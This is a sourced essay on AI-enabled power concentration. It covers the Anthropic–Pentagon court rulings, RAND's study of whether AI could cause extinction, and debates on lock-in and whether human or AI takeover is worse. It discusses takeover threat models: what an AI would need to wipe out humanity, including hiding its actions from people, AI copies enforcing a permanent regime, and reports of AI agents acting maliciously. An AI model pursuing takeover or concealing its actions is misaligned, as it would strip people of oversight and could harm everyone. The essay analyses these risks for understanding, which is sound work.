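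On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, had denied the company due process and had no reasonable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations.

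The appeals court judges disagreed in large part over whether a company must have bad motives to count as a supply chain risk. As CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, the majority thought "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" mattered. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears the government could now use the law to pressure any contractor whose terms it dislikes. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly.

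Neither ruling is necessarily final. The California decision was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

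Both sides say they are resisting an abuse of power. The government sees a danger that an unelected private company could limit what the armed forces do. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, and Hegseth said that other suppliers would never have a "veto" over the department. Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions, but argues that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude is not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. In its request for a rehearing, the company says that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

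The dispute is about contract terms, and neither side was planning a coup, but it is still useful evidence about how checks work when an AI company says no. Courts heard the company's complaints, and one ruled against the president's administration, so institutions had some effect. But Anthropic's restrictions were a weaker check than the word "veto" suggests. Judge Lin found that they existed only in the contract, and that the company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the military used Claude.

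Competition between AI companies also made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. When a government has many suppliers, no single one can dictate to it, but the government can also replace any supplier that refuses its demands. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and even Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy from them.

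## If a few people did take control, would humanity go extinct?

Even if the checks failed and one person or a small group gained control of the whole world, humanity would not necessarily die out. Few people want everyone dead, and rulers usually want subjects, heirs and admirers. Killing everyone is also far harder than killing very many people, because humans live almost everywhere and some would survive nearly any disaster.

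### Would a ruler want everyone dead?

History gives this part of the objection some support. Grace and Young make the point that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. This fits human rulers better than AI, because all the evidence comes from human rulers. An EA Forum post, *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, goes further, arguing that groups with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements that were not catastrophic.

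The record looks worse if one counts peoples instead of countries. Namibia survived colonial rule and became independent in 1990, so it fits Grace and Young's pattern. But between 1904 and 1908, German colonial troops there killed perhaps four-fifths of the Herero and half of the Nama. In 1209, Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in medieval France. It killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 there were no Cathars left in Europe, according to MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). Innocent wanted to stamp out a heresy and presumably thought he was saving souls, so he resembles Grace and Young's idealists more than a conqueror seeking land.

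In both cases the killers spared their own side, so neither is a precedent for extinction. But both cases suggest that conquered peoples tend to survive when the conqueror needs them, fears them or doesn't mind them. Colonial rulers needed miners, farm workers and taxpayers. The EA Forum post relies on examples of "mutually-powerful agents", who can hurt each other. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers, only the ruler's wishes would protect people.

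A few people who took control would probably keep at least some others alive. Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, published by Forethought, compares rule by a person with rule by an AI, and readers on the forum LessWrong argued about what an all-powerful person would do. One reader thought that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want concerns other people. They may want love, or they may want everyone to cower in fear, but both require other people to be alive.

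Another reader replied that Hitler still needed other people's cooperation, and that if he could have replaced anyone with an AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity, though perhaps not the Germans he approved of. This reader also expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones, so an uncaring dictator might not miss people. The first reader thought the need for human company is too strong for that. Nobody has ever held such power, so we can't settle this from the evidence, but even a Hitler who could replace anyone with an AI might leave millions of people alive.

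Idealists are the most likely exceptions. A utilitarian who wanted to fill the universe with pleasure machines, or a negative utilitarian who wanted it empty, would have no place for people. Davidson notes that some people may not care about human extinction as such, and borrows the term "successionism" from the AI researcher Andrew Critch for views that could lead to it. For example, someone who regards AI systems as humanity's worthy successors might not see human extinction as a great loss. People who would act on such views seem to be very rare. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, expected its own followers to survive the apocalypse.

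### Could anyone kill everyone?

The fullest study of the second part is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist on the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove its own starting hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction if it tried, not whether it would try.

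They examined three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even though such a war would be cataclysmic.
- **An engineered pandemic.** They could not determine whether this is a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the climate.** They judged this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

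Survivors are the main obstacle to extinction. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called the difficulty of killing nearly everyone perhaps the most common argument there against extinction. The difference between killing everyone and killing almost everyone therefore matters, but *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups the two together. RAND cautions, however, that a small population living in the ruins would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

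RAND concluded that extinction is not plausible in any of its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). This is RAND's most useful finding on human non-alignment because it counts against the worry that people will blunder into extinction while fighting over control. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* includes one form of that possibility, an extinction-level war fought with AI that obeys its owners. RAND's finding doesn't rule out such a war, since it covers three known dangers and not weapons that haven't been invented yet.

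Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. The list is much less demanding for someone who already rules the world than for an AI that starts with nothing. A ruler would control the physical systems and have little need to hide. If AI also ran the economy, the ruler's machines could carry on without human workers, and the ruler would lack only the objective.

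The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, made a similar criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors seldom take power by killing all their subjects. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, and the country surrendered. The Observatory argues that once an AI, or a group using one, has control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The later history of the Netherlands supports this, since the Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews during the occupation, far more people than they had killed to conquer it.

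A reader objected that losing control to an AI does not make it any easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. That is true of a single war, but a ruler with no rivals would not need to kill everyone at once. The difficulty of killing everyone is therefore a good reason to doubt that a terrorist or a rogue AI could do it from a position of weakness, but it would do little to stop a ruler with complete and lasting control. Humanity's survival would then depend almost entirely on what the ruler wanted.

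Progress in AI since May 2025 affects RAND's nuclear conclusion less than its conclusions about the need for autonomy and deception. The nuclear conclusion depends on how many warheads exist and how widely people are spread, and better AI changes neither. On autonomy, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But the article also mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. A human ruler would depend less on such progress than a rogue AI would, since the ruler could supply the goal and the AI would only have to carry it out.

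### Could one group's rule last forever?

Even if the ruler wants people alive, the result could be an existential catastrophe, a wider term than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), call extinction "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe, and one of their examples is a stable totalitarian regime that the world never escapes. AI Impacts' phrase about limiting "human influence" fits this case a little awkwardly because a dictator is human too, so "human influence" has to mean the influence of people in general.

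But every past dictator has died or lost power, so it is fair to ask why the next one would be different. In the Forethought essay that describes the Cathars, MacAskill lists what used to bring regimes down and explains how advanced AI could remove each cause.

The first is death. Stalin died in 1953, and his successors soon relaxed the terror. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could have gone on ruling and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who did die could leave behind an AI to enforce a constitution. The AI could store copies of itself in many places, and people or machines could restart the original to check that later versions had not drifted from its goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead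 of asking the Supreme Court.

Revolt might become impossible too, because robot soldiers would suppress it and because rulers might control what their subjects want. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. With enough technology, a ruler might choose human children's preferences as well. The population would then sincerely support the regime, which would not need secret police.

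The remaining threats to such a regime are outside rivals and bad luck. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If several powers remained, defence might become so much easier than attack that none could overthrow another, which MacAskill thinks especially plausible between star systems. Better forecasting would protect rulers from floods, epidemics and their own mistakes. Once society had made almost every possible discovery, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power.

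Most of these technologies don't exist yet, so a ruler would first have to stay in power long enough to get them. MacAskill answers with the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for 10 years may use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40.

Longer and longer terms are not enough to make a regime permanent, though. If a regime has a 10% chance of falling in each term, it has a 35% chance of lasting through the first ten terms, or 10,230 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of falling also halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The argument therefore requires the rulers' risk of losing power to shrink quickly enough over time. MacAskill's mechanisms could have that effect, but an army of Stalins might be less stable than he supposes, since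 Stalin had many of his own colleagues killed.

MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That is a judgement about technologies nobody has built, and other people could reasonably put the chance much lower. But the failures of past rulers are also weak evidence against lock-in, because those rulers grew old and depended on other people, and future rulers might do neither.

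Lasting rule is not always a catastrophe, since a dictator might give up power later or a government might lock in laws that most people like. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If an undamaged future is worth 100 points and extinction is worth 0, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so they conclude that the government is the worse choice. But hardly anyone would call a future worth 95 points an existential catastrophe. A lasting regime is an existential catastrophe only if it also deprives most people of most of what the future could have offered them.

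### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

Davidson expects people who seize control of the world to be more self-obsessed and ruthless than average. He thinks some would be sadistic or vengeful, traits he considers less likely in an AI. He grants that a random person may be a safer ruler than an AI, because most people want recognisably human things, such as happiness, love, games and friendship, while an AI's values could be much stranger.

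Selection of this kind can have a large effect even if cruel people are rare. If 1% of people are sadists, and sadists are 20 times as likely as others to seize power, about 17% of those who seize it will be sadists. But Davidson argues that ruthless people often behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to. He also expects AI systems to be kinder than most people, because their developers reward kindness in training. He admits that a takeover would suggest this training had at least partly failed, and that future systems may get more of their training from automated tasks that reward only success. On balance, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

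Several of the LessWrong readers disagreed. One thought Davidson's own arguments made human takeover look better in expectation than AI takeover, though with considerable uncertainty. Another argued that an AI that takes over has goals its makers didn't intend, and that many such goals would lead to everyone's death as a side effect, whereas almost no competent human wants that. A third argued that even terrible rulers rarely care what happens in other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Someone else replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as physics allows would take the resources of those galaxies too.

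Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to give AI good values. If it is easy, even an AI that seizes power may be fairly kind, but if it is hard, its rule could easily be fatal. On extinction alone, the readers have the better case. The traits that worry Davidson would make a ruler more dangerous to live under, but not obviously more likely to kill everyone, since sadists and narcissists need living people as victims or admirers. The ruler most likely to end humanity may be a sincere idealist who got power by luck or whose followers seized it for the cause.

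One of the readers also rejected the idea that a brutal dictatorship is about as bad as extinction, because survivors might one day change things for the better. This reply is strong if the regime can fall. Under a permanent regime, whether survival is better than extinction depends only on how people live, and another reader thought some rulers might cause so much suffering that extinction would be preferable.

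The objection therefore defeats the claim that giving a few people control would probably kill everyone, though there is a small chance that the ruler would be one of the rare people who would accept that outcome. It does not defeat Grace and Young's argument, which requires only a future that most people would find catastrophic. A permanent ruler could bring that about while keeping everyone alive.
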